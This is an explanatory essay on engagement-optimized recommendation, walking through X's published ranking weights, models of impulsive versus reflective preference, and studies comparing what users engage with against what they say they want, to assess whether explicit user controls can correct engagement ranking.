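# Whether user control can correct engagement-optimized recommendation

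## How engagement ranking works and the case for giving users control

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders items for each user from far more material than the user could look through. Recommenders fill the main feeds of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X (formerly Twitter), and other services use them to pick songs, films, news stories and products. Unlike search engines, recommenders usually have no query to work from, so their designers need other evidence of what a person wants.

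Most large platforms use engagement-optimized systems, which rank items mainly by how much engagement they predict: clicks, watch time, likes, comments, return visits and other user behaviour that a platform can measure. Many people say they regret part of what these systems give them. A common proposal is to add explicit control, meaning any way for users to deliberately tell a recommender what to show. Whether that could correct the problem depends a good deal on which part of the ranking process it would change.

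### From candidates to a feed

X offers the best view of engagement ranking because it publishes its code. In 2023 Twitter became the first major platform to publish the formula it uses to weigh different kinds of engagement, according to the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* He said it followed the standard design of most major platforms. The company released the code of a rebuilt system in January 2026 (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*, 2026). It added the working weights on 13 August, according to Antipov's Russian report *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026).

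When a user opens the feed, the system first gathers candidate posts. X (2026) describes two sources in its code documentation: recent posts from accounts the user follows, and posts from the rest of the network that a model matches to the user's past engagement. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the code, puts the total at a few thousand posts. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts that come from blocked authors or contain muted words.

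For each remaining post, a second model predicts how likely the user is to like it, reply to it, repost it, copy its link, mute its author, report it and so on. X's documentation lists fifteen such actions, and according to the walk-through, the later code includes about sixty predictions. The model's main input is the user's engagement history. X says it has removed every hand-written feature from the system and relies on the model to learn from that history what is relevant to each user.

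The predictions then go into a weighted sum:

score(*u*, *p*) = Σ *w*ᵢ × P(*a*ᵢ | *u*, *p*)

Here *u* is the user, *p* is the post and *a*ᵢ is one of the actions. P is the model's estimate of the probability that the user would take that action on seeing the post, and *w*ᵢ is a weight that the company sets. The sum runs over all the actions, and the posts with the highest scores go to the top.

In the August release, a like had a weight of 0.5, a repost 1, a follow 4 and a reply 5. Copying a post's link had a weight of 20, forty times that of a like, as Hutchinson (2026) pointed out in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*. Unwelcome actions had negative weights that were much larger in magnitude: −43.2 for "not interested", −58.8 for muting the author and −234 for a report. The next day X added a note to correct readers who had concluded that one report cancels 468 likes,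 Antipov writes. The weights multiply probabilities, not counts, and a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so with a small weight it would hardly affect the score. By December the weight of a like had risen to 0.708 and that of "not interested" had changed to −55.72, according to Mick in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a commentary on the latest release.

Suppose three posts compete for the top of one person's feed. The example below uses invented probabilities and the August weights, and it leaves out the other actions.

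| Post | Like (0.5) | Reply (5) | Copy link (20) | Not interested (−43.2) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.177 |
| A quarrel about a politician | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.352 |
| An explainer on pension rules | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.001 | 0.197 |

The quarrel ranks first, although this person is four times as likely to like the photo. Its reply term alone (5 × 0.08 = 0.40) is larger than the total score of either other post. If the company counted only likes, the order would be reversed, with the photo first and the quarrel last. If the person taps "not interested" on a few such quarrels and the model's estimate for that action doubles to 0.008, the quarrel's score drops to 0.179 and it falls to second, just ahead of the photo. The taps affect the score only by changing the estimate for one of the predicted actions in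 the sum.

X then lowers the scores of an author's second and later posts, multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow by 0.75, and reshuffles the posts a little for variety. The user sees about 35 of them. X adds the user's responses to the history it uses for its next predictions, and also retrains the model on them. This creates a feedback loop, because people can engage only with posts the ranking has selected.

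On other platforms, too, the core of the ranking is typically a weighted sum of engagement predictions, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which drew on a workshop with staff from seven platforms. The full algorithm often has hundreds of further terms.

### Engagement as a proxy

A proxy is a measurable quantity that someone optimizes in place of what they want, as when a school pursues exam marks instead of learning. Platforms want advertising revenue, returning users, and perhaps some civic good. These goals are little help in choosing one post out of thousands to show someone, because nobody can measure how that single choice affects the person's loyalty a year later. Platforms can use engagement as a proxy because, as Narayanan explains in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social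 Media Recommendation Algorithms*, they learn at once whether and how the user reacted to each post in the feed.

Companies differ over which user responses to count. Facebook combined likes, reactions, reshares and comments under the name "Meaningful Social Interactions". YouTube predicts watch time. It predicted clicks until 2012, by which time clickbait thumbnails had spread across the site. Cunningham and colleagues report that the switch to watch time reduced clicks at first but later raised retention. YouTube had found that clicks were not a reliable proxy for its own goal, and it replaced them with another proxy.

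Engagement ranking keeps people on a platform. In 2020, Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed, and over three months those users spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram. Users whom Twitter had kept on a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38% fewer posts a day. These experiments compared a plain feed with the full production system, including its quality filters, so the whole difference cannot be attributed to engagement prediction. They also measure use, which may not benefit the user. *Behaviorism is Not Enough* (Ekstrand and Willemsen, 2016) recalls a 2014 talk in which Neil Hunt of Netflix granted that the company's key metric, people watching films, could not distinguish between viewers who got value from the service and viewers who were addicted to it.

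Ekstrand and Willemsen, two researchers on recommender systems, divide the available data into implicit signals, which a system picks up from what users do anyway, and explicit signals, which users give on purpose, such as ratings and survey answers. Early recommenders ran largely on ratings. Implicit signals took over because they are plentiful, cost the user no effort and predict future behaviour very well. Their weakness is ambiguity. Someone who likes a picture of a celebrity at the Grammys may care for the artist, the awards or the dress, in an example from Cunningham and colleagues. (A like is a border case in any event: people give it on purpose, but often for the sake of the friend who posted.)

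The two kinds of signal rest on different notions of preference. Revealed preference is what an observer infers a person wants from what the person did. Stated preference is what the person says they want when asked. Reflective preference is what the person would want after informed, unhurried thought. A man who watches political quarrels until two in the morning has a revealed preference for them. In a survey he may say he wants none. On reflection he might want some, but from better arguers and earlier in the day. Platforms cannot log a reflective preference. What people do and what they say are both evidence of it, and much of the dispute over user control is about which is better evidence.

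### Five kinds of explicit control

Explicit controls change different parts of the process. An off switch removes personalized scoring, usually leaving a following feed, which shows only posts from accounts the user follows, often in chronological order. Laws in the European Union and China require some platforms to provide some form of this switch.

Topic settings promote, demote or block items by subject or by another property, such as author, wording or popularity. Some are stronger than others. X removes posts containing a muted word before scoring them, while tapping "not interested", the smallest of these settings, changes one of the estimates that X adds together to score a post.

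A reset discards the record of past behaviour. It can free someone from a feed built on an old obsession, but it gives the system no information about what they want next. If their habits have not changed, the old feed will probably return.

Users who can choose among rankings can replace the scoring rule itself. Ekstrand and Willemsen imagined a set of recommendation methods, each with an explanation, that people could choose from and combine to suit their current purpose. On the social network Bluesky, outside developers supply some of the rankings, which is called third-party ranking.

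Finally, a user can give instructions in plain language, such as "fewer quarrels, more long pieces about gardening", which the system must then turn into terms that a ranking procedure can use. *Pilot* (Goyal, Choi and colleagues, 2025) presents and tests an experimental system for Bluesky in which a language model proposes rules, the user accepts or edits them, and a fixed procedure applies them. The team added this feature after a first trial with seven people, some of whom could put a preference into a sentence but could find no keyword for it. Buttons beside a post have a related limitation, since they convey a verdict without the reason. In the second trial, seven of the ten participants came across a wrong inference about why they had reacted as they did.

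### The control argument

Ekstrand and Willemsen called it "behaviorism" to build and judge recommenders by user activity alone, ignoring what people say when it conflicts with what they do. They accepted that behavioural data work well in many applications, but were concerned about the others. When someone says one thing and does another, they argued, the person may not understand their own desires, in which case a recommender does well to follow the behaviour. Or the person may be unhappy with the behaviour and want to change it, in which case a recommender that follows it makes the change harder. They left open how a designer could tell these cases apart. They hoped control would support users' "better selves" by helping people who want to eat better, use less energy, widen their taste in music or get through a social feed with fewer "hate-reads".

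Others have had a more modest aim. A year earlier, a team at the University of Minnesota added two buttons, "more popular" and "less popular", to the film site MovieLens. Users reported that the lists they had adjusted fitted their preferences better than the originals, though they may have rated these lists more favorably because they had just tuned them. *Putting Users in Control of Their Recommendations*, Harper's paper on the experiment, presents the buttons as a way to repair bad recommendations, not to improve the user's character. Narayanan, writing on Twitter's code for the Knight First Amendment Institute, asked for "more explicit and intuitive controls" so that people could improve their own feeds. Cunningham and colleagues add a commercial motive, since asking people what they want to see can raise retention beyond what engagement ranking achieves. WIRED's *Platforms Can Optimize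 for Metrics Beyond Engagement* makes the case for long-term value to the user as the goal. It was written by people who worked with Meta on a study in which volunteers' Facebook feeds respond to their feedback over several months.

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) treats control as one of many values that a recommender should serve. It describes control as users being able to select what they see, set the type and degree of personalization, and understand the process behind it.

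Together, these writers supply the parts of a single argument, though none states it in full. The argument needs six premises to reach its conclusion that explicit control corrects engagement-optimized recommendation.

1. *Engagement misses much of what users want.* Clickbait is the stock example, since people click on it and think no better of it. Defenders of engagement reply that conduct is harder to fake than talk, and that platforms have already patched the worst gaps with surveys and quality scores.

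2. *What users say when asked comes closer.* People may, however, misjudge their own tastes, or answer as the person they would like to be. Premise 1 leans on this one more than it seems to. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* reports that users did not prefer the political tweets that Twitter's algorithm selected for them, which counts against the algorithm only if their answers deserve more trust than their clicks.

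3. *Given the choice, users will choose accordingly.* Many may stay with the default, the setting that applies when they do nothing, or try the alternative and go back.

4. *The system will carry out the choice.* A company that lives on attention has a motive to offer cosmetic controls, which give a feeling of choice and change little. Stray and colleagues note that placebo controls can raise satisfaction by themselves, and that users may fail to notice even large effects of controls that work.

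5. *Users can do the work this takes.* Few people touch the controls they already have, according to Cunningham and colleagues, and privacy law has long experience of asking individuals to manage settings on their own behalf.

6. *What users want is the right target.* Stray and colleagues ask whether a platform should show dieting videos to someone who requests them and who, by all the signs, has an eating disorder. Other people have a stake as well: the study of Twitter found that ranking by stated preference reduced angry and partisan content but might strengthen echo chambers.

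The argument can fail at any of these points, with different consequences. If users do not choose differently, or cannot do the work a control requires, the control does little good and little direct harm, although the company can cite it in response to complaints. If platforms fail to carry out users' choices, regulators and engineers at least have a specific problem to fix. It is worse if the sixth premise is false, because a control that works perfectly would deliver the wrong thing more reliably.

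Ekstrand and Willemsen had a second reason for control that avoids most of this. They held that technology should allow give and take with its users, and that users who can only accept or reject what a system offers lack something even when the offer is good. That reason would hold even if engagement were an excellent guide to what people want. But it supports control as a form of respect, so someone who relies on it alone can't claim that control will make the feed better.

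## Why engagement is a poor guide to what users want

The argument for user control starts from the premise that engagement misses much of what users want. Random errors would be harmless, because if people occasionally click on things they don't care for or skip things they would have liked, a platform with billions of clicks can average out the mistakes. The premise matters only if the errors are systematic, so that a system can get better at predicting engagement and worse at serving the user.

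*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows mathematically how engagement can fail to reflect users' preferences. It compares a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host can't tell from the empty bowl whether the guest wants more or hopes that someone will move the bowl out of reach.

### A user in two minds

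The model has one user and a stream of items, such as posts or videos. The user has a reflective part, whose judgement counts as what the user really wants, and an impulsive part, which only reacts to the latest item.

The reflective part decides whether to open the app. During a session, it gets an average value *v* from each item while it is interested. After each item, it stays interested with probability *q*. Once it loses interest, nothing later in the session has any value for it. Each item also takes time that the user could have spent elsewhere, worth *W*. An item therefore brings an average net value of *v* − *W* while the reflective part is interested, and −*W* after that.

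The user's impulsive part acts first. Each item hooks it with probability *p*, and the user then moves on to the next item without considering whether to leave. The reflective part decides whether to leave only when an item fails to hook the impulsive part. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the "moreishness" of the content.

On average, the user wants the first 1/(1 − *q*) items of a session and then sits through another *p*/(1 − *p*) before one fails to hook. This gives the expected length of a session, *T*, and its expected value to the user, *S*:

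*T* = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

*S* = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

If *S* would be negative, the user's reflective part foresees this and the user stays away. Moreishness makes a session longer but less valuable.

With invented values of *v* = 3, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.5, a session with no moreishness (*p* = 0) lasts 2 items and is worth 4 to the user. At *p* = 0.5 it lasts 3 items and is worth 3, and at *p* = 0.75 it lasts 5 and is worth 1. At *p* = 0.8 it reaches its maximum of 6 items and is worth nothing. Above that the user quits "cold turkey", so a company raising *p* would see use climb steadily and then stop. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever a company can vary only moreishness, the setting that maximizes session length leaves the user with a value of exactly zero.

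Longer sessions don't show whether users are worse off, because better content also lengthens sessions. If *v* and *q* rise, sessions grow longer and the user benefits. Content that is more enjoyable is often also harder to stop watching, as a funnier video may be. In that case, engagement and value to the user can rise together up to a point, after which value falls while engagement keeps rising. At maximum engagement, the user again gets no value.

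Engagement can be a misleading measure of what users want even when they aren't acting on impulse. Someone who wants to mend a tap may spend longer watching if each video is less helpful, sitting through a series of long ones when one short one would have been enough.

### Why better motives would not fix it

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the company in their model wants only to make its users happy; in an earlier version of the paper they call it "altruistic". It goes wrong because it observes *T* but not *S*, and mistakes *T* for *S*. They accept that profit-seeking may cause much of the trouble on real platforms, but argue that nobody can work out its effect on users without a sound account of how users behave.

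A well-meaning third party would face the same problem. Kleinberg and colleagues consider a browser add-on that re-ranks a platform's content on the user's behalf, based on the user's activity. Without other information, the add-on would also have to favour the most engaging content. Third-party ranking therefore avoids the problem only if the provider has better evidence of what users want than their clicks.

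The difficulty also arises outside feeds. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) describes an algorithm that automates a radiologist's work. It predicts the diagnoses the radiologist makes in the moment, while its builders hope for the radiologist's reflective judgement.

### What a regretted minute costs

In an invented example, feed A holds a user for 20 minutes, 18 of which the user endorses on reflection. Feed B holds the same user for 45 minutes, 12 of which the user endorses. Feed B ranks higher by time spent. But if an endorsed minute is worth 1, which feed is better for the user depends on how much a regretted minute is worth.

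| Worth of a regretted minute | Feed A | Feed B | Better feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 45 | B |
| 0.25 | 18.5 | 20.25 | B |
| 0 | 18 | 12 | A |
| −0.25 | 17.5 | 3.75 | A |
| −0.5 | 17 | −4.5 | A |

Ranking by time corresponds to the top row, where every minute counts the same. B stays ahead as long as a regretted minute is worth at least about a fifth as much as an endorsed one. This could be true, since a person may call half an hour of football clips a waste and still have enjoyed it a little. If regretted minutes are worth nothing, A wins. If each one does more harm than about 0.36 of an endorsed minute does good, the user would be better off never opening B.

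How much a user gives up by watching depends on what they would otherwise have done, which is the *W* of the model. The same 33 minutes may take little from a user in a waiting room and a lot from one watching at two in the morning. A viewing log records how long the user watched, but not what they gave up.

### What Twitter's ranking selected

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Smitha Milli and colleagues looked for such a gap on Twitter in February 2023. They recruited 806 users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the engagement ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about each of these tweets, in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.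 The team had registered its hypotheses in advance.

The table shows the effect of the engagement ranking compared with the chronological one, in standard deviations, which measure how much the answers usually vary. Researchers commonly call an effect of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

| Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets only | +0.75 |
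| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the opposing side | −0.17 |
| Reader's view of their own side | +0.08 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

The last two rows bear most directly on the premise. Across all tweets, people's answers favoured the engagement ranking by 0.06, which suggests that engagement has some connection to what people want. But that is a small advantage for a system that could draw on the whole network and the user's full history over one that showed only the latest posts. On politics, the engagement ranking did worse than the chronological one.

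The chronological feed did not purely reflect users' own choices either, because people often follow accounts that the ranking has shown them. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall. The study measured reactions to single tweets, not lasting changes in attitude. Milli and colleagues note that experiments on Facebook and Instagram found no significant effect of ranking on hostility between political camps over periods of up to three months. X has since rebuilt its system, so the figures describe an earlier version.

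The team also built an alternative feed for each person by scoring the twenty or so tweets that person had judged (1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no") and keeping the top ten. Compared with the engagement ranking, these feeds had more happiness and less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility between political groups.

That last improvement was lopsided. Partisanship fell almost entirely because the new feed showed fewer tweets from the other side. Tweets also became less hostile towards the reader's own side, as readers had in effect asked, but hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The study detected no improvement in readers' feelings about the two sides compared with the engagement ranking.

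The small pool of tweets may have made this worse. Engagement-based ranking had selected about half of it, and civil tweets from opponents may have been scarce. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the feed became much less hostile without showing more tweets from the reader's own side. But the researchers added that rule themselves.

### Behaviour that users do not endorse

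In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) tested a possible cause of the gap between what users engage with and what they want. They argue that people favour their own group more when they decide quickly, so an algorithm that learns from quick decisions will pick up a bias its users would not choose.

In Agan and colleagues' first experiment, 981 people each picked four films from a list of recommendations. Each recommendation had a randomly assigned name that suggested the recommender's race and gender. Some participants had five minutes and a clock that counted down in milliseconds, while others had fifteen minutes and a slower clock. The rushed group was 3.1 percentage points more likely to pick a film if the recommender seemed to be like them, and the unrushed group was 1.4 points more likely, against a base rate of about 18%. The researchers then trained a ranking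 algorithm on each group's choices. The algorithm trained on rushed choices ranked own-group recommendations 2.7 places higher than the others, and the one trained on unrushed choices ranked them about one place higher.

In a second experiment, with 753 white men, own-group preference was 0.5 points in the rushed group and 0.8 in the unrushed group, and neither figure was distinguishable from zero. The trained algorithms still showed the expected pattern, with a preference of 3.3 places for the rushed group and 1.9 for the unrushed group. Agan and colleagues explain that an algorithm averages out much of the noise in individual choices and turns weak tendencies into a consistent ranking. That may well be right, but the evidence that haste increases people's bias still comes mostly from the first experiment.

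They also audited Facebook. In the United States, 662 users shared their screens and rated how much they wanted to see each friend's post among the first 60 items in their News Feed. Among posts that people wanted equally, those from friends of their own race ranked 1.19 places higher. Among 200 users in India, where the researchers compared Hindus and Muslims, the difference was 1.11 places. They detected no bias in "People You May Know", which suggests new friends and learns from decisions that users say they make with more care. The two algorithms also differ in other ways, so care may not fully explain the result.

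A shift of about one place in sixty is small. Figures from a group of 104 users are more telling. Friends of the user's own race had written 44.7% of the ten posts people most wanted to see and 59.9% of the last ten they had reacted to or commented on. The first ten posts Facebook showed them fell in between, at 50.5%.

The two studies' results differ on what happens when a ranking follows people's answers. Such a ranking would show people more content from other racial and religious groups, but the Twitter audit found that it showed them less from the other party. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their own party out of considered preference rather than reflex. If so, engagement has no single bias that a designer could correct in the same way for every kind of group.

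### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Engagement is harder to interpret for short videos, because the app starts each one and the viewer may just let it play. *Mend the Measurement Gap* (Chang, Montazer and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google staff about YouTube Shorts, points out that the same watch time can reflect enjoyment, passive viewing or inattention. Watch time also depends on the video's length. Thirty seconds may be the whole of one video and a sixth of another, and a system that counts the share watched instead of the seconds will favour short videos.

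Their model first uses the video's length, the user's habits and the session so far to estimate how much the user will watch. It treats only the difference between actual and expected viewing as evidence of preference, and uses it alongside likes, dislikes and survey answers. In a 14-day test, the model raised a main measure of viewer enjoyment by 2.67% over the existing system.

Small, accidental differences in watch time can have large effects on recommendations. *Simulating User Watch-Time to Investigate Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations* (2025) reports that differences of 3 to 60 seconds in simulated viewers' watch time led to large and persistent shifts in YouTube's later recommendations. The effect may be smaller for real viewers, who also give other signals.

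The clearest figure for the gap between engagement and what users want comes from Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026). The company asked randomly chosen viewers how well the video they had just seen matched their interests. Viewers confirmed the match for only 48.3% of the videos that Meta's earlier rules had identified as matching their interests. A model trained on the survey answers raised the share to 63.2%. The earlier rules were not the whole ranking system, so this doesn't mean that viewers disliked half of what Reels showed them.

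*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) reports interviews with 20 young Americans who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. The participants blamed the ranking, which they thought put engagement ahead of quality. The researchers chose them because they showed this gap, so the study doesn't show how common it is.

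### The case for engagement data

Engagement data have the advantage that every session produces them, while Meta collects only thousands of survey answers a day on services with billions of users. A ranking system has to score millions of new posts for people who have never answered a survey question about anything similar.

Engagement signals are hard to fake. Anyone can tell a researcher that they love documentaries, but watching one takes an hour. Milli and colleagues note that economists have traditionally trusted people's choices over their answers, because answers may fail to predict behaviour and people may say what they think the questioner wants to hear.

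Engagement and users' stated preferences often agree. Agan and colleagues found that posts people said they wanted tended to rank higher on Facebook. Meta's survey model takes the main system's existing predictions of user behaviour as its inputs, which would be useless if they carried no information about people's answers. When Meta tested the model on more than ten million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reports a similar result from another short-video platform, where training on questionnaires also increased watch time and time in the app during a seven-day test.

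Kleinberg and colleagues can account for such agreement. They prove that a feed which maximizes engagement comes close to the best feed for the user under two conditions: no content is very moreish, and all of it has roughly equal value. If *p* never exceeds α, and the average value of content never strays from some level *v*₀ by more than β, the user loses at most

2β*T* + α(*v*₀ + β)/(1 − α)

where *T* is the expected session length on the user's best feed. The loss shrinks to nothing as α and β do. A library of recorded lectures might meet the conditions. A feed that draws on everything anyone has posted is unlikely to.

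The company results also deserve somewhat less weight, because a change that raised satisfaction but cut watch time would have been less likely to launch or to be written up favorably. The tests show that the old rankings could be improved on satisfaction and watch time at once. They don't show what happens once no such improvements remain, which is when the model predicts that engagement and value will diverge.

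Richer behavioural data would help with some of these problems. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that companies track how many people choose to return as well as how long they stay. If sessions lengthen while fewer people open the app, the likely reason is moreishness.

### What this means for the remedy

The evidence suggests that engagement is quite informative about what people want, but a poor guide in particular cases, such as political posts and autoplaying videos. Anyone who ranks by engagement alone cannot identify those cases.

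The weakness of engagement as a guide is a reason to use other evidence of what users want, but much of this needs no action from users. Meta and YouTube improved their rankings without users changing any settings. Agan and colleagues propose surveying a small sample of people to learn which kinds of content attract more clicks than people think they deserve, then correcting everyone's ranking accordingly. They also suggest that designers compare careful acts, such as sharing an article after reading it through, with reflexive ones, such as hovering over a post. Kleinberg and colleagues discuss breaks in the feed, which give users a chance to reflect and leave. Explicit control has to offer something that these measures do not. It might do so where users differ in ways that no small survey would reveal, or where they have reason to distrust the company's choice of correction.

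A control does not necessarily capture what the reflective part of the user wants either. Tapping a button is also behaviour, and someone in the middle of a quarrel may well tap one to see more of it. In the model, the user is certain to be thinking clearly only before the session starts, which favours settings that people choose in advance and that stay in force while they scroll.

Milli, Agan and Meta all measured the gap against people's answers, so their evidence also depends on the control argument's second premise, that what people say comes closer to what they want. Agan and colleagues concede that there is no definitive way to know someone's "true" preferences, and Kleinberg and colleagues stipulate that the reflective part's preferences are the real ones. If people's answers are unreliable, errors in them account for some of the measured gap, and a feed built on those answers would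 also have errors.

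## Whether what users say they want is what they want

When people say what they want, their answers can mislead in at least four ways.

When users say what they want, they may be describing the person they would like to be. A subscriber who puts a three-hour film about the Holocaust at the top of a rental queue may sincerely want to see it and still leave it unwatched for weeks. Users may also answer according to how they wish to appear. Few people will tell an interviewer that they'd like more "divisive content", and Kim and colleagues avoided such labels in their survey for this reason. Both motives can produce the same answer, but users would have no reason to answer for appearance's sake if nobody else could see what they said.

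People also make up answers on the spot because they are asked for one. In the trials of Pilot, the experimental feed system for Bluesky, some users could give a topic a numerical weight. Goyal and colleagues report that one participant set a weight without reading the number and another picked a value at random. The ranking used both weights as if they reflected real preferences.

Finally, an answer may be true when given and later go out of date. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes people using a browser extension for YouTube Shorts who asked for "New York Restaurants" or "Champions League" because of something going on in their lives. Such a request may be right only until the trip or the tournament ends.

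Better questions can make users less likely to pose or guess, and asking again can replace outdated answers. Answers that express an aspiration are harder to deal with, because it isn't obvious that they are wrong.

### Films for later and films for tonight

In *Mixing virtue and vice* (1999), Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman had people pick three films from a list that mixed light entertainment, such as *Mrs. Doubtfire*, with demanding films, such as *Schindler's List*. Participants had to watch one film right away, another two days later and the third two days after that, according to The Washington Times (2010). Most people picked *Schindler's List*, but most did not choose it for the first day. Crooked Timber's *More on Netflix* (2004) quotes a reader who had quit Netflix, which then sent out DVDs by post, and who recognized the experiment in his own use of the service.

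Economists often explain this pattern by present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to what happens now. In a simple model, a person counts tonight's pleasure in full and multiplies everything later by a factor β less than 1. The table uses invented values and a β of 0.4.

| Film | Pleasure while watching | Benefit afterwards | Value if watched tonight | Value if chosen for next week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
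| Action film | 5 | 1 | 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 5.4 | 0.4 × (5 + 1) = 2.4 |
| Documentary | 2 | 6 | 2 + 0.4 × 6 = 4.4 | 0.4 × (2 + 6) = 3.2 |

The person chooses the action film for tonight and the documentary for next week, though their opinion of the two films has not changed. When both films are in the future, all their benefits are discounted equally, so the person chooses the documentary for its larger total benefit. If the model is right, the choice made in advance better reflects what the person gets from each film overall. This depends on the benefit after watching being real, and a person may also overestimate that benefit.

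Present bias may not fully explain the experiment. According to the reference entry *diversification bias*, people who choose several things at once tend to include more virtuous ones, so they may have chosen some of the demanding films for variety. Similarly, a user who ticks ten interests at once on a settings page may include a few that they would never pick one at a time.

In *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009) looked for the same pattern in the records of Quickflix, an Australian postal DVD rental company. Customers kept an ordered queue of films, could have up to three at a time and paid no late fees. The queue showed which films they had asked for, and the return dates indicated roughly when they watched them. The data covered 4,474 customers and 101,545 rentals over four months in 2006.

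To measure how worthy each film was, the researchers paid 145 volunteers to rate 500 films on how much one *should* watch them and, separately, how much one *wants* to watch them. They subtracted the second rating from the first, then used genre, age rating and other features to extend the scores to the whole catalogue of 17,258 films. The strongest "should" was *Kokoda Frontline*, a 1942 documentary about the war in New Guinea, and the strongest "want" was *The Story of Ricky*, a violent science-fiction horror film.

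Customers put off the worthier films, but not by much. They kept a film about 2% longer if it was one standard deviation further towards "should". The predicted difference between *Kokoda Frontline* and *Alien vs. Predator* was 17%, or a day and a half. Milkman and colleagues also examined 11,964 pairs of films that customers had rented one after the other. Customers returned the two films in reverse order 13.3% of the time when the first was the worthier, and 11.3% of the time when the second was.

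In nearly nine cases out of ten, people returned the films in the order they had asked for them. Some had no chance to do otherwise because the second film arrived after they had watched the first, so the true tendency to keep worthier films longer is probably stronger. When Milkman and colleagues analysed customers individually, only 55% showed any such tendency. Across all customers, it weakened as they gained experience with the service, which suggests that people can learn how far to trust their own plans.

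A rental queue is a more reliable statement of preference than most, because an unwatched documentary takes up one of the customer's three places and keeps another film out. Ticking "documentaries" on a settings page has no such consequence, so the gap between what users say they want and what they watch may be larger there.

### Recommending what people would ideally read

The film studies show that people choose differently when choosing for later rather than for now, but not which choice they are happier with. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) came closer to testing that. The researchers first asked 898 people how much they *actually* wanted to read each of 52 news articles, and how much they would *ideally* want to. They used the answers to train one set of models to predict actual preferences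 and another to predict ideal ones.

In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants rated how likely they were to read each of 42 articles now or save it for later. Each person then received one of ten other articles as a recommendation: the one the models predicted they would actually want most, the one the models predicted they would ideally want most, or one picked at random. The ideal-preference models were more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the actual-preference models were more likely to recommend a salacious paternity scandal.

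Both kinds of tailored recommendation beat the random one on every measure. The two sets of models picked the same article for many people, so the table covers only the 2,504 participants for whom the picks differed. Ratings are on a seven-point scale.

| Outcome | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
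| Felt better off after reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Thought the company had their best interest at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

People given their ideal article enjoyed it less but valued it more. This is hard to explain as posing, because participants who only wanted to look good could also have claimed to enjoy the finance tips.

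The figures for choosing the article should be interpreted with caution. Of the people offered their supposed ideal, 60% said they would prefer a random article from the ten, as did nearly half of those offered their "actual" preference. The models were fairly weak. The article they ranked highest was among the person's own top three about 55% of the time, compared with 30% for a random guess.

The experiment also does not compare what people say they want with what they do. The "actual" models learned from what people said they actually wanted, not from clicks. Khambatta and colleagues therefore compared two ways of asking, and a ranking based on real engagement might have drawn more clicks than a ranking based on either. They also measured the benefits by asking people. Someone who believes they ought to read about personal finance will probably report feeling better off for having done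 so, whether or not they save any money.

Participants had to read the recommended article whether or not they had chosen it, and the advantages of the ideal recommendation were much the same for both groups. On a real platform, though, those who turned the article down would have scrolled past it and missed any benefit. The experiment also covered only one article, so it can't show whether people would come to like such articles over time or tire of them.

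### Building a feed for someone else

Kim and colleagues studied the gap between what young adults say they want in a feed and what they react to. Participants had one minute, with a timer on the screen, to scroll through eight Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then saw eight new posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among them according to how much of each kind they wanted in an ideal feed. The researchers counted a participant as having a gap if they had reacted to a kind of low-quality news post but gave that kind no more than one coin.

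That test is easy to meet. Ten coins across eight posts averages 1.25 each, so someone who spread their coins almost evenly could qualify. Of the 38 people who reached this stage, only four showed no gap, and the researchers excluded them. The procedure also compares hurried reactions with unhurried answers, so some of the difference may come from time pressure.

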